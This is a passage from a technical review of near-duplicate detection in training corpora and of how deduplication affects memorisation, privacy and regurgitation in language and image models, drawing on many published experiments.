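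Redaction can also produce near-copies, and the words that differ between them may be the private ones. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a search tool for journalists that found pages released twice with different parts blacked out, so one copy could reveal names hidden in the other. The tool compares meaning and appearance instead of shingles, but these pairs were still close to its threshold and were the easiest to miss.

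Updated versions are common in medical records. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient. Even if a note took half its text from a single earlier note of equal length, the two would have a similarity of only about 0.33. Exact matching does better on such text. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2023) used about four million notes, mostly from intensive care. It first found sentences repeated within each note, then applied Lee and colleagues' sequence-level tool. Removing both kinds of repeat cut the number of tokens by 41%. Standard phrases without clinical content accounted for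 only about one percentage point of that reduction, so most of the repeated text related to patients' care.

Developers sometimes deliberately keep updated versions of books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection from Harvard's library, counted two editions as duplicates only if their text was nearly identical, and tried not to match an earlier edition with a later one that had clear additions. This makes sense for a library, but it leaves most of the text of such books in the collection twice.

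Short records are missed because they fall below the minimum match length. Lee and colleagues read through matches of 25 tokens and found no false ones, but doubled the minimum to 50 for safety. In a corpus of single news sentences, 90% of the texts were shorter than 50 tokens and so could not match. A name, address and phone number would usually be too short as well. Comparing whole documents helps little if the record is part of a longer page. Even if a 12-word record is the whole document, changing one word in the middle lowers the similarity to 0.23.

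Paraphrases and translations may share no shingles. Silcock and colleagues found near-copies among patents filed in several countries and machine-translated into English, with wording that varied between translations. Finding such pairs requires comparing their meaning. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but only to remove documents that resembled benchmark questions. These copies probably matter least for verbatim regurgitation because they repeat so little of the wording, but they can still repeat a patient's name and diagnosis.

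### Form letters and the opposite error

Jaccard similarity also makes different records look like copies. A hospital might send 2,000 patients the same 300-token letter, changing only a 20-token block with the patient's name, date of birth and record number. Any two letters would share 272 of their 320 distinct five-token shingles and score 0.85. Document-level deduplication would put all 2,000 in one cluster and keep only one. If the personal details were single tokens in seven separate places, the score would be 0.79 and all the letters might stay.

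Lee and colleagues found many pages of this type in C4. Some advertise parking near different restaurants, and others compare the prices of medical procedures at different hospitals, with only the names, places and procedures changed. The researchers treat these pages as near-duplicates, which is reasonable for advertising. But with five-word shingles, the pair of parking pages printed in the paper has a Jaccard similarity of about 0.59 and a pair of flight advertisements has about 0.29, so the check at 0.8 should have rejected both pairs. One possible explanation is that the pages in each pair were clustered through intermediate pages.

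Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, measured the error on 1.6 billion web pages. She had a person judge 1,910 of the pairs that a shingle-based method had matched. The matches were correct for 86% of pairs from different sites but only 34% of pairs from the same site, where pages often shared a lot of standard text around a different main item. Two databases supplied 28% of a larger sample of matches, and every pair she had checked from either database was a false match. Pages in one of them were 200 to 400 tokens long and differed in 10 to 30 consecutive tokens, much like the hospital letters.

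Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for recognising types of document, counts the same circular letter to two recipients as a duplicate, because only the layout matters for that task. In medical data, the letters are about different patients. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues, 2017) lists templates, copying and automatic generation among the sources of near-duplicates in more than ten million notes. Templates about people also occur in news. When Silcock and colleagues compared articles by meaning, their largest clusters tended to be medical reports, crime reports and obituaries.

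Deleting 1,999 letters protects the people named in them but loses their data. It does nothing for the one patient whose letter is kept. That patient's details occur once both before and after deduplication, so a large count of deleted documents is a poor measure of how many repeated private records a pipeline removed. The choice of which letter to keep is also arbitrary from the patient's point of view. Kocur keeps the longest document in each cluster, which may be the one with the most detail.

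Large clusters of this type may also get less checking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says its pipeline accepts some false positives for speed and, in some highly repetitive clusters, removes documents without a full edit-distance check. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, keeps one document per cluster but records the cluster's original size, which it uses to decide which documents to repeat in training. Under such a scheme, the surviving letter and the patient's details in it could appear several times.

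Sequence-level deduplication keeps one copy of the long passages that form letters share, cuts the other copies, and leaves the parts that differ. In a set of 2,000 letters, it removes the standard wording from 1,999 but leaves every name, date of birth and record number in the corpus.

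## Tests of the method against known duplicates

The detection formula and the shingle arithmetic predict which near-copies a pipeline should miss, but measuring what it does miss requires a set of documents whose duplicates are already known. Recall is the share of those duplicates that the method finds. Nobody has a full list of the duplicates in a large web corpus, so researchers have used substitutes: a full comparison of every pair, the output of a second program, copies they made themselves, or the judgement of people who read the texts. The recall they report ranges from below 40% to 100%, depending largely on the substitute and on how much the copies differ. The tests used news, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and computer code. None used private records, so the results apply to clinical notes or emails only if people edit those in similar ways.

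### Recall by the method's own rule

MinHash and LSH do best when the test uses their own definition of a duplicate. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for growing corpora that finds similar documents by searching a graph instead of sorting them into buckets. It reports a recall of 94% to 97% on four corpora of about 30 million documents each, measured against the near-duplicates found by Data Prep Kit, IBM's MinHash and LSH pipeline.

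To check the reference, Bore and colleagues compared the MinHash signatures of every pair among three million web pages, which took five days. Data Prep Kit found 92% of the duplicates that this comparison identified at a similarity of 0.7 or more. If both rates hold for the same documents, FOLD finds at least 86% to 89% of those duplicates, and perhaps a few more that Data Prep Kit missed.

The 92% recall is probably the best available measurement of how much LSH itself misses on ordinary web text. Data Prep Kit marks about 40% of this crawl as near-duplicates, so the missed 8% would be roughly 100,000 documents in the sample of three million. Recall must be lower than average for heavily edited copies. The pipeline uses 112 hash functions, and if it splits them into 14 bands of 8, as FineWeb does, a pair with a similarity of 0.7 has only a 56% chance of becoming a candidate. In that case,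 an overall recall of 92% means that most duplicates in the crawl had a similarity well above 0.7 or had several other copies to match.

Even the five-day comparison only estimated similarity. With 112 hash values, the standard error at a similarity of 0.7 is about 0.04, so some pairs near the threshold are misclassified. This may partly explain why prefix filtering scored only 0.82 in the same test, even though in principle it should miss no pair above the threshold. Prefix filtering looks for rare shingles that two documents share and then calculates the documents' exact similarity.

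Yang and colleagues compared PUFFER only with an ordinary LSH index that had the same settings, and the two made the same decisions. The test used artificial documents of 40 shingles. Every near-copy had a similarity of 0.9 to its original, and unrelated documents had nothing in common. With 16 bands of 8, the setting in the paper's other experiments, LSH finds 99.99% of pairs at 0.9 but only 61% at 0.7. The test therefore confirms that PUFFER follows the LSH rule, as intended, but it includes no pairs that LSH would be likely to miss.

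Their run on real text is more informative about recall. They took 2.5 billion documents derived from Ai2's data pool for Olmo 3, divided them into 100 batches, and compared each batch with itself and all earlier ones. The system removed about 2% of the first batch and about 40% of the last. The rate of duplicates within each batch stayed roughly constant, so searching only the last batch would have missed about 95% of the documents that the full search removed from it. Some of the removals were probably false matches, because the system does not verify them. Still, the result supports the earlier estimate that searching random shards separately leaves most small groups of near-copies in place.

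### Agreement between two programs

Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, built a corpus of Armenian news and checked their deduplication with other programs. Their own program used 14 bands of 8 hashes on five-word shingles. They aimed for a similarity threshold of 0.72 instead of the usual 0.8 because reprinted news stories often differ more than other web duplicates do. They replaced every digit with a zero before comparing, so that a changed date or price would not lower the score.

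On a 1% sample, the datasketch library found 449 duplicate documents, of which the main program had already flagged 430, or 96%. Arakelyan and colleagues also ran NVIDIA's NeMo Curator on a separate sample of 100,000 documents, using the same bands but 30-character shingles. The two programs made the same decision about 99.2% of the documents, though NeMo Curator reproduced only 71.9% of the clusters exactly. The median similarity was 0.79 for clusters that both programs found and 0.62 for those that only one found.

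The researchers conclude that the programs are equivalent except near the threshold. That seems fair, but comparing their results can't identify the copies that both programs missed. The detection formula can be used to roughly estimate how many there are. The table assumes that each program finds a pair independently, with the probability the formula gives for 14 bands of 8.

| Similarity of the pair | Both find it | Only one finds it | Neither finds it |
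|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.62 | 7% | 39% | 54% |

More than half the pairs at 0.62 would not appear in either program's output. The values in the last column should be higher if the programs tend to miss the same pairs, which is likely because they read the same cleaned text.

Arakelyan and colleagues also searched for near-copies shared between their training text and three sets of 20,000 test documents. They found matches for at most 0.045% of the test documents, but they used the same MinHash procedure as before, which was likely to miss any pair it had missed the first time. A separate count of exact shared paragraphs came to only 103 across the three sets. That is more reassuring, although the count misses any paragraph with even one changed word.

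After removing the near-duplicates from his Polish corpus, Kocur made a stronger check with a different measure, containment. In a random sample of 2,944 documents, about 1% of the corpus, 180 (6%) had at least half of their shingles somewhere in the rest of the corpus. The matching shingles can come from several documents, so some of the 180 may be newspaper issues that repeat advertisements or notices from many others.

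The 51 documents with a containment of at least 0.9, which included the repeated newspaper issues and double scans described earlier, are harder to explain that way. At the same rate, the whole corpus would hold about 5,100 such documents, while MinHash had removed 418. Even if the 5,100 are all in pairs, so that only half are surplus, the method left about six surplus documents for every one it removed. Some of these may have been pairs above the 0.8 threshold that LSH missed by chance, but the newspaper issues fell below it.

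### Recall by human judgement

Silcock and colleagues set out to build a collection in which people had found every duplicate. Old newspapers made this feasible because they reprinted agency stories within a day or so, which limited the search. The researchers took the front pages of 973 American newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. A program first grouped articles that shared as little as 1% of their five-word shingles. Research assistants then split the groups that were wrong, merged those that belonged together, and checked every article that was in no group. Two people labelling the same pairs agreed on 98.1% of them. Including some further articles for training neural networks, the collection, called NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs.

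Two articles in NEWS-COPY are duplicates if they come from the same original article, however much an editor cut it or a scanner garbled it. An article updated with later news counts as different, as does another agency's report of the same event. By this definition, many duplicates share little exact wording, and their average similarity on five-word shingles is 0.23, as mentioned earlier.

The researchers compared four methods. One was MinHash with ten hash functions, and another calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair. The other two used neural networks. A bi-encoder turns each article into a list of numbers and is trained to give copies of the same article similar lists. The re-ranking method takes the closest pairs from a bi-encoder and runs each pair through a second network, which processes both articles together. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, which measures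 how well a method's clusters agree with the human ones. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Method | All test articles | 1930 only | 1974 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash and LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full comparison of shingles | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

A full comparison can't miss a pair because of an unlucky hash, yet it scored only 1.3 points above hashing and 16.5 below the bi-encoder. Most of the loss must therefore come from the similarity measure. The test used only ten hash functions, far fewer than the 64 to 9,000 that developers use on training corpora, but adding more functions or bands would recover little of the loss. Small differences in score may not mean much, since the full comparison did worse than hashing in the 1930 results. The researchers had chosen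 the thresholds on the 1955 articles, and the best threshold for one year's scans may not suit another's.

Cleaning the text by replacing nearly every word with its closest dictionary spelling raised the scores somewhat, to 81.1 for the full comparison and 75.9 for hashing. Using longer shingles of 15 words lowered the scores to 60.9 and 59.4, respectively.

The index combines two errors, missed duplicates and false matches. Silcock and colleagues reached similar conclusions with pairwise F1, which also combines them because it averages recall with precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates). In their larger run, on ten million newspaper articles, hashing found 486,460 reprinted articles with an average of 11.55 copies each, while the bi-encoder found 810,080 with an average of 6.41. The average in the labelled data is 6.3, so hashing seems to have made both errors, missing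 many groups of duplicates and wrongly merging others.

That run used 15 bands of 2, and the detection formula shows why it both missed duplicates and matched unrelated articles. Labelled duplicates have an average similarity of 0.30 on three-word shingles, the length that worked best. At that similarity, 15 bands of 2 find 76% of pairs, but they also match 14% of pairs at 0.1, and a corpus of ten million articles contains vast numbers of unrelated pairs that share a little wording. FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 would avoid nearly all of those false matches but would find fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs at 0.30.

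These newspapers are an extreme case, so the researchers also tested both methods on about 13 million modern web news articles from C4. Hashing, with ten-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8, found 30,844 clusters, while the bi-encoder found 323,913. The researchers then examined samples of the clusters that only one method had found, and judged 44% of those from hashing and 20% of those from the bi-encoder to be wrong. By these figures, hashing found roughly a tenth of the genuine clusters that either method found.

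A well-built pipeline would probably do much better than a tenth. The hashing run placed only 0.6% of the articles in any cluster. Lee and colleagues, using 9,000 hash functions and shorter shingles, classed 13.63% of a larger news collection as near-duplicates. The collections differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it means that the tenfold difference describes one weak configuration, not MinHash in general.

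### Copies made for the purpose

Khan and colleagues used scientific papers and treated two texts as duplicates if they came from the same paper. They collected 24,000 papers, added second copies of 1,000 of them, and extracted the text from the PDFs with five programs. Two copies of a paper could therefore contain different extraction errors, as two clinics' scans of the same letter would. They also deleted random tokens from 419 documents.

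The best F1 score came at a similarity threshold of 0.6, and stricter thresholds did worse. The researchers tried 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 but nothing between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best value could lie a little higher than 0.6. The poor result at 0.8 is partly due to the software's settings. With 128 hash functions, the software uses 9 bands of 13 hashes for that threshold, which finds only 40% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Using more than 128 hash functions brought little improvement.

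Some developers set thresholds much stricter than 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a threshold of 0.95, with seven-character shingles, for comparing samples used in post-training, the stage after a model's main training. At that threshold, a copy can have roughly one new word in seventy and still count as a duplicate. This suits a developer who wants to keep as many training tasks as possible, but two extractions of the same paper could easily differ by more than that.

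MinHash still did better than the other methods Khan and colleagues tried, which also compare literal text. Methods that look for repeated paragraphs flagged too many documents that had no duplicate. Methods that count how many of a document's n-grams have occurred before came closer to MinHash, but missed many duplicates at high thresholds and flagged many documents without duplicates at low ones.

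For *RETSim* (2023), Zhang, Vallis and colleagues made about 400,000 altered copies of Wikipedia texts in 41 languages, changing up to a quarter of the characters, words, sentences and paragraphs in each. A method succeeded if it returned the original as the closest match to the altered copy. MinHash succeeded 53.8% of the time, and the researchers' own small neural network 97.7%. Every method scored 100% on unaltered text. MinHash did worst on typing errors inside words. Its results varied widely by language, from 81% in Korean to 17% in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so word shingles probably work poorly on it.

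This test is harder than deduplication in one respect, because the original had to rank first, whereas a pipeline only has to detect that a document resembles another. Zhang and colleagues used ten hash functions, as Silcock's group did, and ten values allow only eleven different similarity scores, so ties must have been common. The 53.8% is therefore a poor guide to how many near-copies a training pipeline would find. The weakness with scattered typing errors applies more generally, because it comes from the shingles.

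### How recall falls as copies change

Research on copied computer code has millions of labelled pairs sorted by how much they differ, which the text collections lack. Programmers distinguish four types of clone. Type-1 clones are identical apart from spacing, layout and comments. Type-2 clones also differ in names or fixed values. Type-3 clones have had lines added, deleted or rewritten, and Type-4 clones do the same job with different code.

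BigCloneBench, the standard test collection, has over 8 million labelled pairs of functions from 25,000 software systems, according to *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection* (2023). It divides Type-3 clones by similarity into "very strongly" Type-3 (0.9 and above), "strongly" Type-3 (0.7 to 0.9) and "moderately" Type-3 (0.5 to 0.7), and groups those below 0.5 with Type-4 clones. Its labels are less direct than those of NEWS-COPY. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) explains that the makers identified large classes of functions that do the same job, then used software to sort the pairs into types, without anyone inspecting each pair.

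*Multi-threshold token-based code clone detection* (2020) gives the recall of the tool CloneWorks with a single similarity threshold of 77% and with several searches at different thresholds.

| Clone type | Similarity | Single threshold | Several thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Same code | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Type-2 | Same structure, changed names or values | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Very strongly Type-3 | 0.9 to 1 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
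| Strongly Type-3 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 37.5% | 59.6% |

Recall stays high until similarity drops below 0.9, then falls steeply. *SourcererCC* (2015) reports a similar pattern for another tool, which finds all Type-1 clones, nearly all Type-2 clones and 61% of the strongly Type-3 ones. Both tools compare the tokens that two pieces of code share, regardless of order, and neither uses MinHash, so the fall again comes mainly from the measure and the threshold. A threshold of 77% falls within the range from 0.7 to 0.9, so a tool that uses it will reject many pairs in that range even when it compares them. *Oreo* (2018), which describes a tool designed for the harder clones, notes that other tools hardly detect them.

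A 100-token record with two or three scattered changes also falls in the range from 0.7 to 0.9 if the shingles are five tokens long. Code differs from prose, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. But a clinical note with a few corrected readings is closer to a strongly Type-3 clone than to the nearly identical copies that dominate a web crawl.

### A small experiment with GPT-3

These tests measured whether a method finds duplicates, and none measured memorisation. The closest to doing so is a small experiment by Silcock and colleagues on ReCoRD, a reading test in which a model must supply a name missing from a sentence about a news article. The bi-encoder found near-copies of 519 ReCoRD texts in the C4 news collection, while hashing found near-copies of two. The researchers judged only 3% of a sample of the bi-encoder's matches to be wrong. The near-copy was often a longer version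 of the same article that included the test sentence with the name filled in.

GPT-3, whose training data included this kind of web news, gave the right name for 42 of 50 questions with a near-copy in the collection and for 35 of 50 without one. The difference could easily be chance, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Supplying a name is also much less than reproducing a passage word for word. Still, the experiment hints that a model may learn details from near-copies that hashing misses, in this case usually a person's name or another specific fact.

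## Models trained with and without deduplication

Researchers can measure how much deduplication reduces memorisation by training one model on the original corpus and another on a deduplicated version, then comparing how much training text each reproduces. This is expensive, and most of the public evidence for text comes from two sets of models. Lee and colleagues trained the first set on C4 in 2021 and found that removing duplicates cut copying roughly tenfold. The research group EleutherAI trained the second set, Pythia, on the Pile, where deduplication made almost no difference. Both sets are small by current standards, but later writers still rely on them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, calls deduplication standard practice and cites experiments on the 2021 models as evidence that it reduces memorisation.

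### A tenfold reduction on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on the original C4, one on a version without the near-duplicate documents MinHash found, and one on a version without repeated runs of 50 tokens. The table shows the share of tokens in each model's unprompted samples that fell inside copied 50-token runs, after one and two epochs (passes through the data).

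| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed with MinHash | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token runs removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The MinHash row is the best direct evidence that removing near-duplicates with MinHash makes language models repeat less of their training text verbatim. MinHash removed only 3% of the documents, so most of the copied output must have come from a small part of the corpus, probably the mass-produced pages in the largest clusters.

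After the second epoch, the original model copied six times as much as the MinHash model, down from ten times after the first. Copying rose in both cleaned models and fell in the original one, and the paper doesn't explain the fall. Developers who repeat their best documents several times, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, will probably benefit less from deduplication than these models did after one epoch.

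Removing exact runs worked slightly better than MinHash, but the test favours exact-run removal because both match exact runs of 50 tokens. A model that reproduced a form letter with one wrong word every thirty tokens would score zero on this test.

Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of real documents and counted a continuation as copied if its edit similarity to the real one was above 0.8. The original model copied more than 40% of the time when the prompt came from a duplicated training document. Both cleaned models still copied more often from duplicated documents than from unique ones, and the researchers suggest that stricter deduplication may be necessary. The difference may also arise because duplicated pages often follow a template, which makes them easier to predict even for a model that has seen few copies.

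### Further tests of the same models

Two papers from 2022 took new measurements of these models but did not train new ones, so if one of the three original runs was unusual, it affected all the results.

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models, one trained on the original data and one trained on the same data with repeated 50-token runs removed. The first model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, about 21 times as many as the second, which produced 68,090. The cleaning removed only exact repeats, so this result is not evidence for MinHash or LSH. Kandpal and colleagues left near-duplicates as an open problem.

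"Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models" reports three membership inference tests on text that the models had generated. The score is the chance that a test ranks a passage copied from the training data above a new one, so guessing scores 0.5. Deduplication lowered two of the scores, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third test compares the model's probabilities with those of a small version of GPT-2, and its score fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. An attacker would get far fewer copied passages from the deduplicated model but could use the third test to recognise them about as well.

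These tests score near chance overall on passages that occur only once, but the best one still identified 10% of such passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of new text. That is 100 times as many as guessing would identify at the same error rate.

Kandpal and colleagues found that models produce a passage with ten copies in the training data a thousand times as often as a passage with one, so output grows roughly with the cube of the count. This allows a rough estimate of the effect of copies that LSH misses. Suppose a weak LSH setting leaves two or three copies out of ten. If the same curve holds between one and ten, the model would produce the passage 8 to 27 times as often as if a single copy remained, but 37 to 125 times less often than before cleaning. Deduplication within 32 random shards leaves 8.7 copies out of ten on average, which would reduce output by only about a third. These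 estimates treat every remaining copy as exact, and altered copies may count for less.

Carlini and colleagues prompted all three models and grouped the passages by how often they occur in the original C4. Of the passages that occur fewer than 35 times, the original model completed 3.6% exactly, while the model trained without repeated 50-token runs completed 1.2%. Deduplication helped with passages that occur up to about 100 times, but not with more frequent ones. Passages that occur at least 408 times were significantly easier to extract than less frequent ones, even from models trained on deduplicated data.

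The researchers suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes must be imperfect, and that removing duplicates under one valid definition will leave others that count as duplicates under another. This is plausible, because a passage with hundreds of exact copies probably also has many altered ones, which the sequence-level tool can miss.

But some of these passages may have been easy to predict. In another part of the study, GPT-2 models that had trained on different data correctly completed about 6% of test passages from the Pile. Most of these completed passages were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. In C4, the passages with 138 to 158 occurrences consisted mainly of blank space. The paper does not report a similar baseline for the deduplicated models, so it is unclear how much of the remaining copying comes from near-copies that survived deduplication.

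Deduplication did not clearly reduce counterfactual memorisation, which is measured by comparing models trained with and without a passage. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports much the same distribution of scores for the original C4 as for the version cleaned with MinHash. This is consistent with the tenfold reduction. A document with many near-copies scores low even before cleaning, because models trained without it have usually been trained on another version. The high scores come from rare text, which deduplication doesn't remove.

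The researchers also noted that the cleaning was fairly conservative. They still found near-copies in the cleaned corpus, including placeholder pages from a school-alumni website that had the same wording but each named a different person and school. The edit distances between these pages were close to the threshold for removal.

### Almost no reduction on the Pile

EleutherAI trained Pythia models in eight sizes, once on the original Pile and once on a deduplicated version. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and counted a sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile had memorised 1.62% of its sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile had memorised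 a slightly smaller share than those trained on the original.

Part of even that small reduction comes from how memorised passages are counted. A memorised passage with 100 copies can count up to 100 times in the original corpus but only once after perfect deduplication, so a model could have memorised exactly the same passages and still have a lower score.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by counting distinct passages in the models' output. They generated a billion tokens from each model and looked for 50-token sequences that also occur in the training data. They then estimated how many such sequences they would find with unlimited output.

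| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, original | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, original | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

The deduplicated models copied slightly more of their output from training data than the original models did. The estimated total of memorised sequences was 5% lower for the smaller model and almost unchanged for the larger one. These totals are rough lower bounds. For the largest GPT-Neo model, the same method gave an estimate of 3.6 million, but Nasr and colleagues found over 30 million sequences when they generated far more text. They conclude that the deduplication was too coarse to reduce memorisation much, and they do not explain the higher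 copying rate.

A known flaw in the comparison is that every model trained for the same number of steps, although MinHash and LSH had reduced the Pile from 300 billion tokens to 207 billion (*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024). The models trained on the deduplicated data therefore went through it about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues suggest that this may have offset the benefit of deduplication.

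Other results give a rough idea of how large that effect could be. In a model with 117 million parameters, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled copying. Lee and colleagues' MinHash model copied only 1.4 times as much after its second epoch as after its first. Scaled to an extra half-epoch, these results imply 1.2 to 1.8 times as much copying. Dividing the deduplicated Pythia models' copying rates by those factors gives rates from about 6% above the original models' rates to 40% below. The extra training could therefore hide a moderate benefit of deduplication, but not a tenfold one.

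Differences between the tests may explain some of the rest. Nasr and colleagues excluded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers, while Lee and colleagues describe no such filter. The two groups also prompted their models differently. When both tested GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues found that more than 5% of its output was copied, and Nasr and colleagues found 0.16%. If much of the copying that deduplication prevented on C4 was repetitive text, a test that excludes such text would show a smaller benefit.

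The deduplicated Pile still contains many repeats. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of what the deduplicated Pythia models memorise, lists a Bible passage with 175 copies and part of a legal citation with 86. Comparing whole documents misses quotations like these. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 memorised passages with more than five copies each for every deduplicated Pythia model it studied.

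Model size could matter too. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size within the GPT-Neo family raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points in a test set weighted towards repeated text. A larger model may need fewer copies to memorise a passage, so the copies that deduplication misses could do more harm. Two sizes of Pythia are too few to test this, and results from them are not evidence that the tenfold reduction on C4 would carry over to today's much larger models.

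### When the data differ in other ways

Comparing models from different developers can show a much larger gap, but it is weak evidence about the effect of deduplication. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT models, which Meta had trained on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters had memorised a smaller share of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But Meta had also left out parts of the Pile and added many other sources, so Carlini and colleagues could not separate the effect of careful cleaning from the effect of different data.

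The C4 and Pythia comparisons have a milder form of this problem. Removing 31% of the Pile's tokens also changes the mix of subjects and styles, because some kinds of text have more copies than others.

The evidence for computer code is indirect. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) reports a strong correlation between how often a piece of code occurs in the training data and how often it occurs in a model's output. The researchers infer that removing duplicates could reduce memorisation, but they did not train a model to test this. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) finds less memorisation in code models than in models trained on ordinary language. Its researchers did not know exactly what data the code models were trained on, so they could not tell whether deduplication was the reason.

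### Near-copies in image models

Experiments with image generators provide better evidence on near-copies. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of a generator released in 2022. The developers generated images from 50,000 captions in the training data and checked by hand the ones that looked most like the originals. They found a few hundred copies, mostly simple graphics, and every copied image had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain the same drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

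To find near-duplicates, OpenAI used a neural network that judges how similar two images look. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so it grouped the images into clusters and compared only those within the same cluster. In a test on part of the data, one round of clustering found 85% of duplicate pairs, and five rounds with different clusters found 97%, much as extra bands increase the recall of LSH.

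The developers removed almost a quarter of the images and trained two models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated data. They reran the 50,000 captions on the deduplicated model and found no copies, even when they compared each output with the whole training set. This result is consistent with a true copying rate of up to about 1 in 17,000. Human judges slightly preferred the deduplicated model's images.

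The search probably missed some near-duplicates, but the test detected no copying of them. This is encouraging for methods that miss a few copies from large groups. But OpenAI's method recognised images of the same clock showing different times as near-duplicates, while MinHash may miss text with an equally small change if it breaks up enough shingles.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, compared two models with the same design. One was trained on data with only exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with near-duplicates removed as well. The researchers generated 500 images for each of the 350,000 captions whose images had the most duplicates, and treated an image as potentially memorised if at least ten of the 500 results were nearly identical. Removing near-duplicates as well as exact ones reduced the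 number of potentially memorised images fivefold.

The reduction can also be much smaller. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, reproduced 1,280 training images before deduplication and 986 after, a fall of 23%. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and models usually train on it for many epochs, so even an image with no duplicates is repeated many times.

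How developers match images also affects what remains. According to *MemBench* (2024), developers deduplicated Stable Diffusion 2's training data by web address, which misses copies of a picture on different sites. The model still reproduced some training images, though fewer than the previous version. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), the same model produced no exact copies but many "template" copies, which mostly matched a training image but varied in some part. *Finding DoRI* (2025) confirmed 32 clearly memorised images in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

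More recent experiments have added duplicates instead of removing them. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model memorised the duplicated images but generalised from the rest. *SolidMark* (2025) reports more memorisation as the number of copies grows, even when each copy has a different border colour. However, its test counted an image as memorised if the model recalled any of its borders, so an image with more copies also had more chances to be counted.

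### Private details and partial overlaps

None of the comparisons on C4 or the Pile looked separately at private records. Lee and colleagues counted phone numbers, common phrases and famous quotations alike, and noticed that much of the copied text was fairly harmless. They warn that deduplication is not enough to protect medical records or bank passwords, which they say should never be in training data.

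Nearly all the text comparisons also counted only exact copies. A model that gets one digit of a date wrong would pass such a test while still revealing a patient's diagnosis. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) measured approximate copying in GPT-Neo and in both versions of Pythia. It found more in Pythia than in GPT-Neo, although both families were trained on the Pile. It also found that a filter that blocks exact copies as the model writes reduced approximate copying in both families, but slightly less in Pythia.

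Later studies have compared deduplication with other ways of limiting repetition. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds it less effective than a method that adjusts how often the model trains on each text as training proceeds. Even without duplicates, models memorise some texts much earlier than others, so some will be memorised if every text gets the same number of passes. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts deduplication to personal data by removing records that repeat an email address, whatever the surrounding text. The paper uses this as the main baseline for its own method, which alters repeated addresses and keeps the records.

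*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports the retraining experiment closest to the problem of private records. The researchers fine-tuned a model in stages on text that contained email addresses but no exact duplicates of the emails they studied. Across 30 stages and five repetitions of the training, they found 177 cases in which a further stage led the model to reproduce an address. For each case, they retrained that stage without any text containing the names in the address. The retrained model still reproduced the address in 10 of the 177 cases.

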